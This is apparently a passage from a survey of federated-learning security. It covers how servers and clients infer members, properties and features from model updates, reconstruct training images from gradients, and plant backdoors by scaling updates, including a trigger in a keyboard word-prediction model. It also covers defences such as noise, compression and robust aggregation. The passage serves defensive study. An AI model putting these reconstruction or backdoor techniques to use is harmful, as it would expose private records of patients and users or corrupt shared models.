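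Training a model to expose data noticeably changes its behaviour. Carletti and colleagues let a model train normally for 150 rounds, then replaced it with one altered by SEER or by Geminio, an attack that lets the server specify in words which images to target, such as "human faces". The model's accuracy on the client's own data collapsed. They therefore have each client compare its losses under the new model with its losses under the model it kept from its last round. A phone that takes part only once can't make this comparison because it has no earlier model.

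Wang and Li's detector checks a model for tampering by running five trial training steps on 128 records, which takes less than a second on a desktop computer with a good graphics card. It clearly flagged the attack by Wen and colleagues, the only attack for which Wang and Li report detection scores. A cruder test looks for one record dominating a batch's gradient, but it raises false alarms because this also happens in honest models, as Wen and colleagues note.

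Detection only helps if clients run the checks. Diana and colleagues assume that clients apply the server's model "without verification", but give no evidence. None of these papers reports how many deployed clients inspect the models they receive. Hospitals could easily inspect them, since they have staff, agreed architectures and models from earlier rounds. On phones, the company that runs the server often also writes the app that would do the checking, so a check could catch an intruder or a rogue employee on the server, but not the company itself.

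### Tampering in order to read

When a server alters the model to expose clients' data, the harm is a loss of privacy, so this is an inference attack despite the tampering. The server sends a client the altered model, and the client returns an honest update, which the server reads for private data. A poisoner instead aims to damage or steer the shared model. The server can discard the altered model and continue training the real one, so the final model may be as good as if the attack had not happened. A client may still mistake the altered model for a poisoned one, since both can perform badly on its data. Rules that screen clients' updates for corruption can't prevent the attack, because the updates are genuine and the server applying the rules is the attacker.

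## Learning membership, properties and missing features without full reconstruction

An attacker can learn something private without recovering any record. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training data, but must already have that record, or most of it. If several hospitals train a model only on cancer patients, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns that the neighbour has cancer.

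Membership inference can also reveal a missing value. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) describes an attacker who lacks one confidential entry in a person's record, such as a diagnosis. The attacker tests a version of the record for each possible value and infers the missing entry from the version that the test identifies as training data.

### How training marks the records it uses

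Training lowers the loss on the records it uses, so their gradients shrink. In the one-parameter model that predicts y as wx, the record (3, 6) has a gradient of −18 at w = 1. After one training step on that record, w is 1.9 and the gradient is −1.8. The record (2, 1), which was not used in the step, has a gradient of 4 before the step and 11.2 after. Anyone with both records and both versions of the model can compute these four gradients and guess which record the client used.

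In a real network the difference is less obvious, because general patterns learned from some records also improve the fit to others. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, trained a second neural network to detect the difference. For each record, this network takes the loss, the model's output and the gradients for every layer, computed on five versions of the model from different stages of training. It returns the probability that the record was in the training data. To train it, the attacker needs records whose membership it already knows. In the federated experiments, the attacker knew half of the target's training data, which is a generous assumption.

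An active attacker can make the mark stronger. It moves the parameters along the target record's gradient instead of against it:

θ ← θ + γ ∇L(x, y; θ)

Here (x, y) is the target record and γ sets the size of the step, which raises the loss on that record. If another client holds the record, its next round of local training sharply lowers the loss again. If no client holds it, nothing counteracts the change, and the record's gradient keeps growing as the attacker repeats the step. The attacker sends a false update, as a poisoner does, but its aim is to provoke a response that reveals whether a client holds the record. A malicious server can also isolate a client by withholding the other clients' contributions, so that they no longer obscure the effect of that client's data on the model.

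The table shows the share of correct answers with four participants, where guessing would give 50%. The photographs are from CIFAR-100, and the model for them is a DenseNet, a common image network.

| Attacker | Photographs | Hospital stays | Shopping records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client that only observes | 72.2% | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Client that raises the loss | 76.7% | 66.4% | 69.8% |
| Server that only observes | 79.2% | 66.4% | 72.4% |
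| Server that raises the loss | 82.1% | 69.5% | 75.4% |
| Server that raises the loss and isolates the client | 87.3% | 71.7% | 82.5% |

Membership inference is more accurate in late training rounds than in early ones. On another image network, AlexNet, an observing server that had five versions of the model identified membership correctly 57% of the time when the versions came from the first 25 passes through the data, and 85% when they came from passes 100 to 300. Nasr and colleagues explain that a model learns general features first and details specific to individual records later. A client's attack becomes less accurate as participants are added, falling on AlexNet from 89% with two participants to 67% with five. Long training with few participants is much more typical of a small hospital consortium than of a network of phones.

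If the model has an embedding table, an attacker can test membership directly using the rows that reveal words. Melis and colleagues applied this to lists of places people had visited. The attack never missed a list that was in the training data. But its positive answers were correct 99% of the time for batches of 100 and 62% of the time for batches of 2,000, because a large batch can contain all of a person's places by chance.

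### Newer membership tests

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *United We Defend*, compared seven attacks that follow a record through successive versions of the model. Ten clients trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for up to 100 rounds, each making one pass over its own data per round. The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Without a defence, the seven attacks scored between 0.65 and 0.89.

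Two clients then protected themselves by clipping their gradients and adding noise. Six of the attacks fell to between 0.50 and 0.54, but the seventh, SeqMIA, still scored 0.81. Testing only the other six would have made the defence look almost perfect. This is also a reason to be cautious about the figures in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026). The review reports that distillation defences, in which one model learns from another's outputs, typically cut attack accuracy to about 50 to 55%. Bai and colleagues argue that such defences mainly protect a single finished model and fail against attacks that use its history.

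Their own defence has a group of clients train on only some of their classes in each round, so the model sees each record less often. The clients also add noise that cancels when the server combines their updates. With two clients in the group, all seven attacks scored between 0.50 and 0.58, and the model lost about one percentage point of accuracy. However, when only some clients use a defence, their records can begin to behave differently from other clients' records, and an attacker can use that difference.

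In a 2025 benchmark exercise, NIST invited researchers to attack federated models trained on soybean genes. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the attack with the best overall score. The attacker was a server that could only query each of four clients' models, working with one colluding client. It had to decide which client, if any, had trained on each of 73 records. It trained seven classifiers on the models' predictions and combined their scores with each record's loss, using the colluding client's known records to learn how to weight them.

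The attack was right for 53% of the records, compared with about 26% for guessing. When the clients trained with weak differential privacy (ε = 200, where a smaller ε means stronger protection), this fell to 38%. With ε = 10, it was 25%, no better than guessing. In separate simulations, the models classified about 93% of the test plants correctly without protection and 80 to 85% with ε = 200. With ε = 10, the setting that stopped the attack, the models largely failed to learn and classified only 16 to 47% correctly, when guessing would give 25%.

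With so few records, the 38% was not statistically distinguishable from the next-best entry's 29%. The task also favoured the attacker, because the clients trained for 100 passes on a few plants with 125,767 gene variants each, which encourages a model to memorise. But some records can be more exposed than an average suggests. For the colluding client's unprotected model, where the correct answers were known, a test based on loss alone found 12 of the 13 members while misclassifying at most one of 103 non-members.

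### Properties the model was never meant to learn

If clients train a model to tell men from women in photographs, an attacker can use property inference to find out whether the people in them wear glasses. Melis and colleagues describe an attacker that has its own photographs of people with and without glasses and proceeds as follows:

1. In each round, compute gradients at the current shared model from batches with the property and from batches without it.
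2. Train a classifier to tell the two kinds of gradient apart.
3. Subtract its own contribution to get the other clients' combined update.
4. Run the classifier on this update.

The attack works because a network's early layers separate images by many visible features, including some the task doesn't need, and the gradients depend on those features. Averaging the classifier's scores over many rounds lets the attacker infer a property of a client's whole dataset.

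With one target and one attacker, the attacker could infer whether the people in a batch were Black with an AUC of 1.0, and whether they wore eyeglasses with an AUC of 0.94, although the model's task was to recognise gender. Race and gender were almost uncorrelated in these data. The test favoured the attacker because half of the target's batches contained only people with the property. In a harder test, where only half of the photographs in a batch showed a particular person, the AUC was still above 0.8 for three of the five people tested. For review texts, the AUC exceeded 0.95 when a given author had written just 30% of the batch.

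Adding participants weakened the attack on photographs. Its AUC was about 0.8 with 12 participants and lower with more. Under FedAvg with three or five participants, the attack could detect two people whose photographs made up 80% of one client's data, but it failed for two others. Timing can reveal which client has the property. In one test, the score rose from near 0 to almost 1 as soon as a client with photographs of the target person joined the training.

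The attack by Melis and colleagues needed only combined updates, so hiding individual updates does not remove this risk. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists a later attack that infers properties from the global model even under secure aggregation.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* argues that property inference poses little privacy risk because it reveals facts about a dataset rather than a person. It makes an exception for a federated client whose data concern only one or a few people, as the data on a phone usually do. *FedMeNF* (2025) tests such an attack by having the server try to infer from each client's model whether the client owns a saloon, an SUV or a coupé.

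### Drawing a typical member of a class

Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, showed how one client can produce pictures of a class that only another client has. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, consists of a generator that makes pictures and a second network that judges whether they look real. In this attack, the shared model acts as the judge. If only the victim has images of the digit 3, the attack goes like this:

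1. The attacker downloads the shared model and trains a generator to make images that the model classifies as 3.
2. It gives these images a false label, trains its copy of the model on them and uploads the result.
3. The victim's next round of training must separate real 3s from the falsely labelled ones, which teaches the shared model finer details of real 3s.
4. The attacker downloads the improved model and continues training the generator.

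The generated digits were noticeably clearer when the attacker used the false label than when it only observed. In a test with faces, 40 clients each had photographs of one person, and a 41st client with no photographs produced a recognisable likeness of a chosen person.

Hitaj and colleagues state that the generated face was not in the training set. The generator is trained to produce a picture that the model classifies as a typical member of the class, not to match a client's gradient, and many pictures may qualify. Melis and colleagues point out that such a picture resembles the training data only if all members of the class look alike, as photographs of one person do. When they tried the method on a gender classifier, it produced a generic female face, which did not indicate whether any particular woman was in the data. They also object that the false-label step assumes one client has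 all the data for a class, and they know of no real deployment like that.

The attack is therefore a serious threat when a class represents one person, but less so when it represents a disease. A picture of an invented patient mostly shows what the disease looks like, which any useful diagnostic model has to learn.

### Working out another party's columns

In vertical federated learning, the parties already know whose records they share, so membership inference doesn't arise. Each party keeps its own columns of data about those people secret. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* that the trained model's predictions can reveal the values in these columns, even if cryptography hides every other step of the computation.

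In their example, a bank knows that a credit card applicant is 25 and has an income of 2,000. A financial technology company knows that the same person has a deposit of 8,000 and shops online three times on average. Their joint model is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum z of the four values for each of three classes and turns the sums into probabilities v. The logarithms of two probabilities differ by exactly as much as the sums do:

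ln v₁ − ln v₂ = z₁ − z₂

The bank sees the probabilities (0.867, 0.084 and 0.049) and knows the weights. With d for the deposit and s for the shopping figure, filling in what it knows leaves two equations:

0.0003 d + 0.01 s = 2.434

−0.0002 d + 0.03 s = −1.511

The solution is d ≈ 8,012 and s ≈ 3.05. The small errors come from rounding the probabilities.

With c classes there are c − 1 such equations, so the bank can solve exactly for up to c − 1 unknown features if the equations are independent. In a test with 11 classes, Luo and colleagues recovered 10 missing features out of 48 without error. A yes-or-no model gives only one equation, so the bank can solve exactly for only one unknown feature.

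Other models need different methods. A decision tree outputs only a class, but the bank can rule out every path through the tree that contradicts its own columns or the result. In a small example, this left one path, which showed that the applicant's deposit was above 5,000. For neural networks, the attacker collects many predictions and trains a generator to estimate the missing columns from the attacker's own. The generator is adjusted until the joint model's predictions on the completed records match the collected ones.

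The generator also works on logistic regression when there are too many unknowns for an exact solution. On bank marketing data with 40% of the features missing, its mean squared error was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for random guesses. Random guessing is a weak baseline because the variance of the guesses adds to the error. Always guessing 0.5 would give an error of roughly 0.16 to 0.18.

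Rounding the probabilities to one decimal place stopped the equation-solving attack but hardly affected the generator. *PRIVEE* (2025) tests a defence that alters the probabilities before releasing them. In one test on CIFAR-100, the generator's error was 1.80 under this defence, compared with 0.93 and 0.48 under two forms of differential privacy.

The values that the parties exchange during the computation can also leak information. *VTarbel* (2025) describes attacks in which the party with the labels searches for inputs that would produce the intermediate outputs it received, much as gradient matching does, or trains a network to translate those outputs back into features. The party without labels can also infer the labels from the gradients it gets back.

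### What each attack requires

These attacks recover less information than reconstruction, but they usually require the attacker to know more beforehand. *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) classifies membership, property and class-representative attacks as needing several rounds and some prior knowledge, whereas recovering training inputs can require only one round and no prior knowledge.

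| Information recovered | What the attacker must see | What it must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Model versions or updates from several rounds, or a client model's predictions | The record itself, and usually some known members and non-members |
| A property of a client's data | Individual or combined updates | Examples with and without the property |
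| A typical member of a class | The shared model as it improves | The class label, but no examples of the class |
| Another party's features, from predictions | The joint model and its predictions | Its own columns for the same people |
| Another party's features, from exchanged values | The other party's intermediate outputs | The other party's part of the model, or data for training a network to reverse it |

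## How much leaks under realistic training

In August 2025, one security conference published two papers with opposite conclusions about gradient-matching attacks. *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls them "notably constrained, fragile, and easily defensible" in practice. *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a server can still reconstruct clients' images in realistic settings. Both papers study an honest-but-curious server that searches for images that would produce one client's update. They differ in the attacks they run and in what they count as a successful reconstruction.

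### Local steps and batch size

In many attack papers, the server receives a FedSGD gradient of a single batch. Du and colleagues let the client take several steps before sending its update. In their first test, the client trained a randomly initialized ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-10 or eight CIFAR-100 photographs, using all of them in every step. The server treated the total change in weights as a single gradient. One attack searched over pixels with a total variation penalty, and the other used an image generator. The table gives the average LPIPS, where lower means the reconstruction is closer to the original.

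| Data and attack | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 0.019 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| CIFAR-10, generator | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.155 | 0.198 |
| CIFAR-100, pixels | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.117 | 0.227 |
| CIFAR-100, generator | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.121 | 0.185 |

Du and colleagues treat an image with an LPIPS above 0.1 as unrecognisable. By that standard, the pixel search on CIFAR-10 fails after two steps, although they write that the server can still reconstruct the data at that point.

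The small model wx + b shows where the error comes from. At w = 1 and b = 0, the record (3, 6) gives the gradient (−18, −6). With a learning rate of 0.01, the client moves to w = 1.18 and b = 0.06, where the same record gives (−14.4, −4.8). The two gradients average (−16.2, −5.4). An attacker who takes this average for a gradient at the starting model still gets x = 3 from the ratio, but solving 2(3 − y) = −5.4 gives y = 5.7 instead of 6. Further steps add to the error. Du and colleagues derive a similar error for a deep fully connected network, where a mistake about the model's output carries back through the layers to the input.

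In a second test, the client trained once on each photograph in batches of four, so ten batches covered 40 photographs. The pixel search's LPIPS rose from 0.017 for one batch to 0.145 for ten. Giving the server the client's training settings lowered the ten-batch figure only to 0.143. In the standard round that Avent and colleagues describe, the server normally knows these settings because it sends out the training program, though Du and colleagues argue that a server usually lacks them.

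These results depend on how the attack handles the hidden steps. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) presented an attack designed for several local passes. A later method by Xia and colleagues models the hidden steps more closely and still worked after 250 of them, though on small untrained networks. Local training therefore hinders a server that ignores the hidden steps much more than one that models them.

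Larger batches also weaken the search. With FedSGD, Du and colleagues found that attacks worked on images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels and on batches of fewer than 30. In an appendix, they count a CIFAR-10 image as leaked if its reconstruction has a PSNR above 18 dB and an LPIPS below 0.1. With the pixel search, 35% of images leaked in batches of 10, 4% in batches of 20 and none in batches of 50. But a low average can hide a serious leak for one person, because with ten attempts per batch the search still recovered the most exposed image in 47.5% of batches of 20.

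### Too many unknowns or a poor search

An attacker reconstructing images from a gradient has one equation per model parameter and one unknown per pixel value. Du and colleagues argue that if the unknowns outnumber the parameters, at least one other batch produces the same gradient, so even a perfect search can't tell which batch is the client's. Their tests stay far below this limit, since a ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and 100 CIFAR photographs contain only 307,200 pixel values. Du and colleagues expect the practical limit to be much lower, because models are sparse and attackers have limited computing power.

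Fan and colleagues argue that noisy reconstructions come from a failed search, not from other images that match the client's gradient equally well. They attacked single images in a small fully connected network with iDLG, which infers the label first. The attack stopped at noisy images whose gradients were 0.15 to 0.2 away from the client's. When they instead added noise to the true image, changing each pixel value by 16 levels out of 255, its gradient moved by less than 0.1. The noisy copy of the true image was therefore a better match than the images the attack found. This is good evidence for single images, but it doesn't rule out that different large batches could match the same gradient.

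Fan and colleagues' own attack, FedLeak, makes two main changes to the search. It matches only the half of the gradient entries with the largest magnitudes, and it looks slightly ahead at each step to avoid overshooting. They illustrate the second change by minimising x². At x = 0.5 the slope is 1, so a step of size 1 lands at −0.5, where the slope is −1. Blending the two slopes with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.4, so the search moves to 0.1 instead. On CIFAR-10 batches of 32, the first change raised the PSNR from 15.1 dB to 21.3 dB.

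Fan and colleagues chose realistic settings by reviewing published applications and the examples in federated learning software. Batches usually contained 16 to 64 records, most models were convolutional, and clients commonly took either one step or one pass through their data. In the main tests, clients trained a ResNet-10 pretrained on ImageNet. The server had the learning rate and batch size and inferred the labels, but it had no batch statistics and no data resembling the client's.

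With one step per round, FedLeak reached 23.1 dB on CIFAR-10 batches of 16 and 19.8 dB on batches of 64, while three older attacks stayed between 8 and 12 dB. On batches of 64 skin-lesion images, each 224 × 224 pixels, FedLeak reached 22.2 dB. Such a batch has 9.6 million unknown values, about twice the number of parameters in a ResNet-10, so the gradient can't determine the batch uniquely. The search still found a good approximation, partly because it favors smooth images.

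Local steps weakened FedLeak too. On images of lung and colon tissue in batches of 16, its reconstruction quality fell from 18.4 dB after one step to 13.6 dB after 12, which is roughly one pass through a client's 200 images. Fan and colleagues accept that extra steps mitigate the attack effectively but lower model accuracy by about five percentage points. The attack stopped working when the server saw only the combined update of three such clients.

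### What counts as a reconstruction

After 12 steps on the tissue images, FedLeak's average LPIPS was 0.34, more than three times Du and colleagues' limit for a successful reconstruction. Three volunteers compared the reconstructions with the originals and found a strong overlap in content for 20% of them. Fan and colleagues present this as a significant vulnerability. A hospital could hardly accept the exposure of one scan in five, even though most of the images were not recovered.

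A fixed LPIPS threshold also works poorly across different kinds of images. In *Cracking Federated Privacy*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed single face photographs with an average LPIPS of 0.45 and a PSNR of 20.6 dB, and they describe the faces as recognisable. A threshold chosen for tiny photographs would reject these reconstructions too.

The next table compares tests of local steps. In each test, the server had access to the model and to one client's individual update. PSNR is in decibels, and higher values mean closer reconstructions.

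| Study | Client's data | Model | What else the server knew | Effect of more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 4 small photographs, all used in every step | ResNet-18, untrained | Learning rate, number of images | LPIPS rose from 0.02 (1 step) to 0.25 (8 steps) |
| Fan and colleagues | 200 tissue images, batches of 16 | ResNet-10, pretrained | Learning rate, batch size | PSNR fell from 18.4 (1 step) to 13.6 (12 steps) |
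| Zhu, Yang and colleagues | 1 face photograph | ResNet-18, untrained | Number of images | PSNR fell from 21.6 (1 step) to 15.0 (2 steps) |
| Xia and colleagues | 50 small photographs, batches of 10 | Small convolutional networks, untrained | True labels, learning rate | PSNR fell from 26.1 (100 steps) to 23.9 (250 steps) |

The rows differ too much to rank the attacks, but PSNR or LPIPS worsens with more steps in all four. Zhu, Yang and colleagues conclude that leaks are strongest when clients, such as some phones, can run only small batches and few steps.

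They also compared seven attacks in a common framework, where FedLeak reached only 14 dB on single CIFAR-10 photographs. Fan and colleagues had reported 23 dB for batches of 16, although larger batches should be harder to reconstruct. The models started from different weights, and the implementations may also have differed, so a poor result in someone else's framework is poor evidence that an attack is weak.

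### Training stage, architecture and image content

Du and colleagues trained nine image networks with FedAvg for 100 rounds on CIFAR-10 and attacked each one throughout training. On VGG-11, the PSNR stayed below 10 dB from about the fifteenth round. They conclude that gradient matching works only early in training. They attribute this to the gradient, which changes smoothly with the image in an untrained model, making the search easy, but erratically in a trained one. Fan and colleagues also find untrained models easier to attack, but their explanation, that the gradient is more sensitive to the image early in training, is hard to reconcile with Du and colleagues' account.

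Stronger attacks also work later in training. Zhu, Yang and colleagues first match the gradient's direction to get a rough picture, then its magnitudes to add detail. For single CIFAR-10 photographs, their reconstructions averaged 33 dB over five stages of training, from an untrained ResNet-18 to one with 95% accuracy. For faces, the average was only 14 dB. The images were new to the model, as they would be when a client has just joined. A hospital whose records have been used in training for many rounds may leak less, because training on a record shrinks its gradient.

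Some design choices that improve a network also expose its training data. Skip connections carry a layer's input past the layer and add it back later, which keeps gradients from fading in deep networks. Du and colleagues found that cutting just one skip connection in a ResNet clearly weakened the attack, especially when the connection was near the input. In GoogLeNet, matching only the gradient of one early block, which holds 2.3% of the parameters, improved the LPIPS from 0.20 to 0.09. This fits FedLeak's success with partial matching and suggests that attacks on the full gradient, which Du and colleagues mostly used, understate the leak.

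The content of the image matters too. In their ImageNet tests, the attacks reproduced the outline of a clock but not the time it showed, and the background of a sign but not its text. They missed these details even though the server had extra information, with batch statistics in one attack and a generator trained on ImageNet in the other. A high similarity score may therefore overstate the harm if the sensitive part of a scan is a name printed in the corner, but a blurry picture may be enough to reveal a large lesion.

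### Compressing the update

Clients often compress updates to save bandwidth, which also removes information. Quantisation rounds each entry to one of a few values; 2-bit quantisation allows at most four. Sparsification, or pruning, keeps only some entries, usually those largest in magnitude, and sets the others to zero. A client that keeps half of (0.9, −0.4, 0.1, −0.05) sends (0.9, −0.4, 0, 0).

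Du and colleagues tested these methods with 100 clients and FedAvg. The attacked client had ten images and took one step on all of them, so it sent the server an ordinary gradient. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, 2-bit quantisation stopped the attacks and reduced accuracy by at most 5%. Sparsification also worked in most cases, but they counted accuracy losses of up to 30% as acceptable. In one test with a transformer, ROG, the attack that reconstructs small images and enlarges them, still reached an LPIPS of 0.09 on sparsified updates, which is a leak by their standard.

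On the tissue images, Fan and colleagues found that quantisation could lower FedLeak's score below 10 dB, but the model's accuracy then fell to 10%, worse than guessing among the five classes. They tested 32, 16, 8, 4 and 1 bits, but not the 2 bits that Du and colleagues recommend, so the results don't directly conflict.

A more basic weakness of pruning is that it keeps the entries that help the attacker most. FedLeak did about as well with the largest 20% of entries as with the full gradient, but got very little from the smallest 20%. Zhu, Yang and colleagues tested pruning using single face images and an untrained ResNet-18 model. Their attack reached about 22 dB when the client removed 30% of the entries, 17 dB at 70% and 14 dB at 90%.

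Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, published in November, treat every such defence as a function that turns the true gradient g into a defended gradient g′. A good defence should let training reach nearly the same loss as before and keep the attacker far from the data. For the second condition they prove that any data whose gradient exactly equals g′ must differ from the true data by at least

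‖g′ − g‖ / l

where l is the largest rate at which the gradient can change with the data. Changing the gradient more therefore forces an exact match further from the truth.

Their own defence, NODE, adds random noise at right angles to the gradient g and scales it to the length of g. If g were (1, 0), a client using a cosine of 0.2 between g and the noisy gradient would send (1, 4.9) or (1, −4.9). The component along g, which lowers the loss, is unchanged, and the noise shrinks as the gradients shrink during training. In a model with millions of parameters, almost any random noise is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so most of the advantage over fixed-size noise probably comes from the scaling.

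The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. SSIM (structural similarity) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and is 1 when they are identical. The cosine search is the attack from *Inverting Gradients*.

| Defence | Model accuracy | SSIM, cosine search | SSIM, CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Pruning 90% of entries | 89.7% | 0.04 | 0.85 |
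| Noise of fixed size (0.004) | 85.1% | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| NODE, cosine 0.2 | 90.3% | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Pruning appears to work very well against the cosine search but barely at all against CI-Net, which adjusts a generator's weights. But Ren and Zhang used sigmoid activations, and Guo and colleagues found that CI-Net works only on networks with those activations, so the SSIM of 0.85 is close to a worst case. On ImageNet, CI-Net's SSIM against pruning was 0.11.

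NODE's bound covers an attacker who looks for data that exactly reproduce the defended gradient, but not one who knows about the defence. An attacker who knows about it and suspects which images a client used could compute those images' gradient and check whether its cosine similarity with the update is 0.2.

### Attacks that the image tests leave out

The September 2026 attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi can passively recover most of a batch of 128 photographs exactly, if the client sends a FedSGD gradient and the network begins with a fully connected ReLU layer. It doesn't search over pixels, so it avoids the difficulties that make gradient matching fail. Du and colleagues test only attacks that search for images. Their review says that an honest-but-curious server can recover data by solving equations only for a single image and a shallow model, which is no longer true.

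They also expected language models to be hard to attack because the models are large and train on large batches. But SOMP recovered short film reviews almost completely after 20 local passes at a learning rate typical of fine-tuning.

These attacks don't contradict what Du and colleagues measured on convolutional networks, but they show that their conclusion can't extend to federated learning as a whole. A consortium that trains a convolutional network with many local steps on large batches faces much less risk from a curious server than one that sends FedSGD gradients from a tabular-data model or fine-tunes a language model on a few documents.

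### Evidence from real deployments

All these results come from simulations, mostly on public datasets. None of the studies documents anyone reconstructing a client's data from a working federated system. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence of how often this happens, because a client would see no sign of an attack by an honest-but-curious server.

There is also little evidence about how real systems are trained. Du and colleagues assume that a client typically holds thousands or tens of thousands of records, which means far more local steps than anyone tested in these two papers. Fan and colleagues take their settings from published applications and the default examples in software libraries, but many of the applications don't state a batch size or the number of local steps. They also cite a review of 89 medical applications, of which only six used differential privacy and most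 used no active defence. Many such projects may therefore rely for protection on batch sizes and numbers of local steps chosen for other reasons.

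## How poisoning differs from inference

A client can damage the shared model without knowing anything about the other clients' data. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training records, for example by relabelling pneumonia scans as healthy, and then trains as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update itself, so it need not match any real training. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) note in *XFED* that data poisoning has done little to lower the overall accuracy of federated models, and most recent research concerns model poisoning.

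An untargeted poisoning attack makes the model worse on all inputs, while a targeted one causes particular errors and leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged. A backdoor is a targeted attack that ties the error to a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image. A hospital that tests a backdoored model only on scans without the trigger will not detect the backdoor.

### The scaled update

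*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that one client can plant a backdoor in a single round. The triggers were ordinary features of the input. An image model learned to label green cars as birds, and a keyboard model learned to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

Training on such examples and sending the result doesn't work, because averaging dilutes the attacker's update and later rounds soon erase what remains. The attacker therefore enlarges the update in advance. Let uᵢ be the update from client i and γ the number by which the server divides the sum of the updates:

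wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (1/γ) Σᵢ uᵢ

The attacker trains a model x that does the normal task well and also contains the backdoor. It then sends γ(x − wₜ), where wₜ is the current shared model. The server divides this by γ when it averages the updates, which leaves x − wₜ. Late in training, the other clients' updates nearly cancel out, so the new shared model is approximately x. For example, if a parameter is 2.0, the attacker wants 2.3 and γ is 100, the attacker sends 30 instead of 0.3.

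With γ at 100, the shared model's accuracy on the backdoor task rose to almost 100% immediately after the attack and then declined gradually. Its accuracy on the normal task did not fall. Backdoors planted in early rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted near the end of training tended to last. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, an attacker who controlled eight of them achieved an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write in their introduction that data poisoning needed 400 participants for the same effect, but their results section gives the share as 2.5%, which would be about 2,000.

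An update 100 times the normal size is easy to notice, and a server can shrink any update that exceeds a fixed size. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes a variant in which the attacker keeps its update small enough during training that it stays within the limit after scaling. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls replacing the model in one round highly effective but less realistic in practical systems than a slower attack in which malicious clients submit backdoored updates over several rounds.

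### Point by point

| | Inference | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Reads private information from updates or models | Writes a change into the shared model |
| Usual attacker | The server, sometimes a client | A client, or an intruder on its device |
| Property broken | Privacy | Availability or integrity |
| Visible trace | None if the attacker only observes; an altered model if the server interferes | Unusual updates, lower accuracy, or errors on certain inputs |
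| Measure of success | Similarity to the original data, or the share of correct guesses | Lost accuracy, or the share of trigger inputs that produce the intended error |
| Who must defend | The clients, or a protocol that doesn't rely on trusting the server | The server |
| Form of guarantee | A limit on what an observer can learn about one record | A limit on how far corrupted updates can move the combined update |

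The server's operator has little need to poison updates, since it could release a bad model directly. Researchers studying poisoning therefore usually assume an honest server, whereas those studying inference usually treat the server as the main potential attacker. In their 2020 survey, Lyu and colleagues list only participants as able to poison and only the server as able to recover training inputs. The survey is out of date on the second point, since Shrikanth and colleagues recovered other clients' sentences while acting as a client.

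Successful poisoning always leaves a trace, because its goal is to change the model, although a backdoor can be very hard to find. An honest-but-curious server leaves no trace, and it can store an update and analyse it years later with a better attack. The damage from inference is also harder to repair. An operator can restore a model from before the poisoning, but nobody can make a reconstructed scan private again.

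Lyu and colleagues point out that only the server can run defences against poisoning, and that it has only the updates to work with, so it can't search the clients' training data for triggers or clean it before training. But a client can protect itself against inference to some extent, for example by adding noise, even if no other client does.

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change what an observer sees, while robust aggregation limits how much a minority of clients can change the combined update. Neither guarantee implies the other. A server that rejects every false update can still read the honest ones. If updates are hidden from the server, it may still include a poisoned one in the average.

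### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, whether through malice or a fault. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a single Byzantine client can force any weighted average to take any value, provided its weight isn't zero. The client works out what the others contribute and sends whatever brings the average to its chosen value.

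Suppose four honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 for one parameter, and an attacker sends 50. The mean is 10.8, far from every honest value. The median, the middle value after sorting, is 1.0. If the attacker sends 5,000 instead, the mean rises to about 1,001 and the median stays at 1.0.

The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end leaves 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, with a mean of about 1.03. The server applies either rule to each parameter of an update separately.

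*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses both rules. Let α be the share of Byzantine clients, n the number of clients and r the number of records each client holds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the trimmed mean's error is of the order of

α/√r + 1/√(rn)

Recruiting more clients shrinks only the 1/√(rn) part of the error. If the share of attackers stays the same, the other part shrinks only when each client has more data. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) adds that this rate requires the server to drop at least as many values from each end as there are attackers. The rate also requires a strongly convex loss, which rules out ordinary neural networks.

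Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. (They named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire.) With n clients, of which up to f are Byzantine, the server proceeds as follows:

1. For each update, find the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours. This is the update's score.
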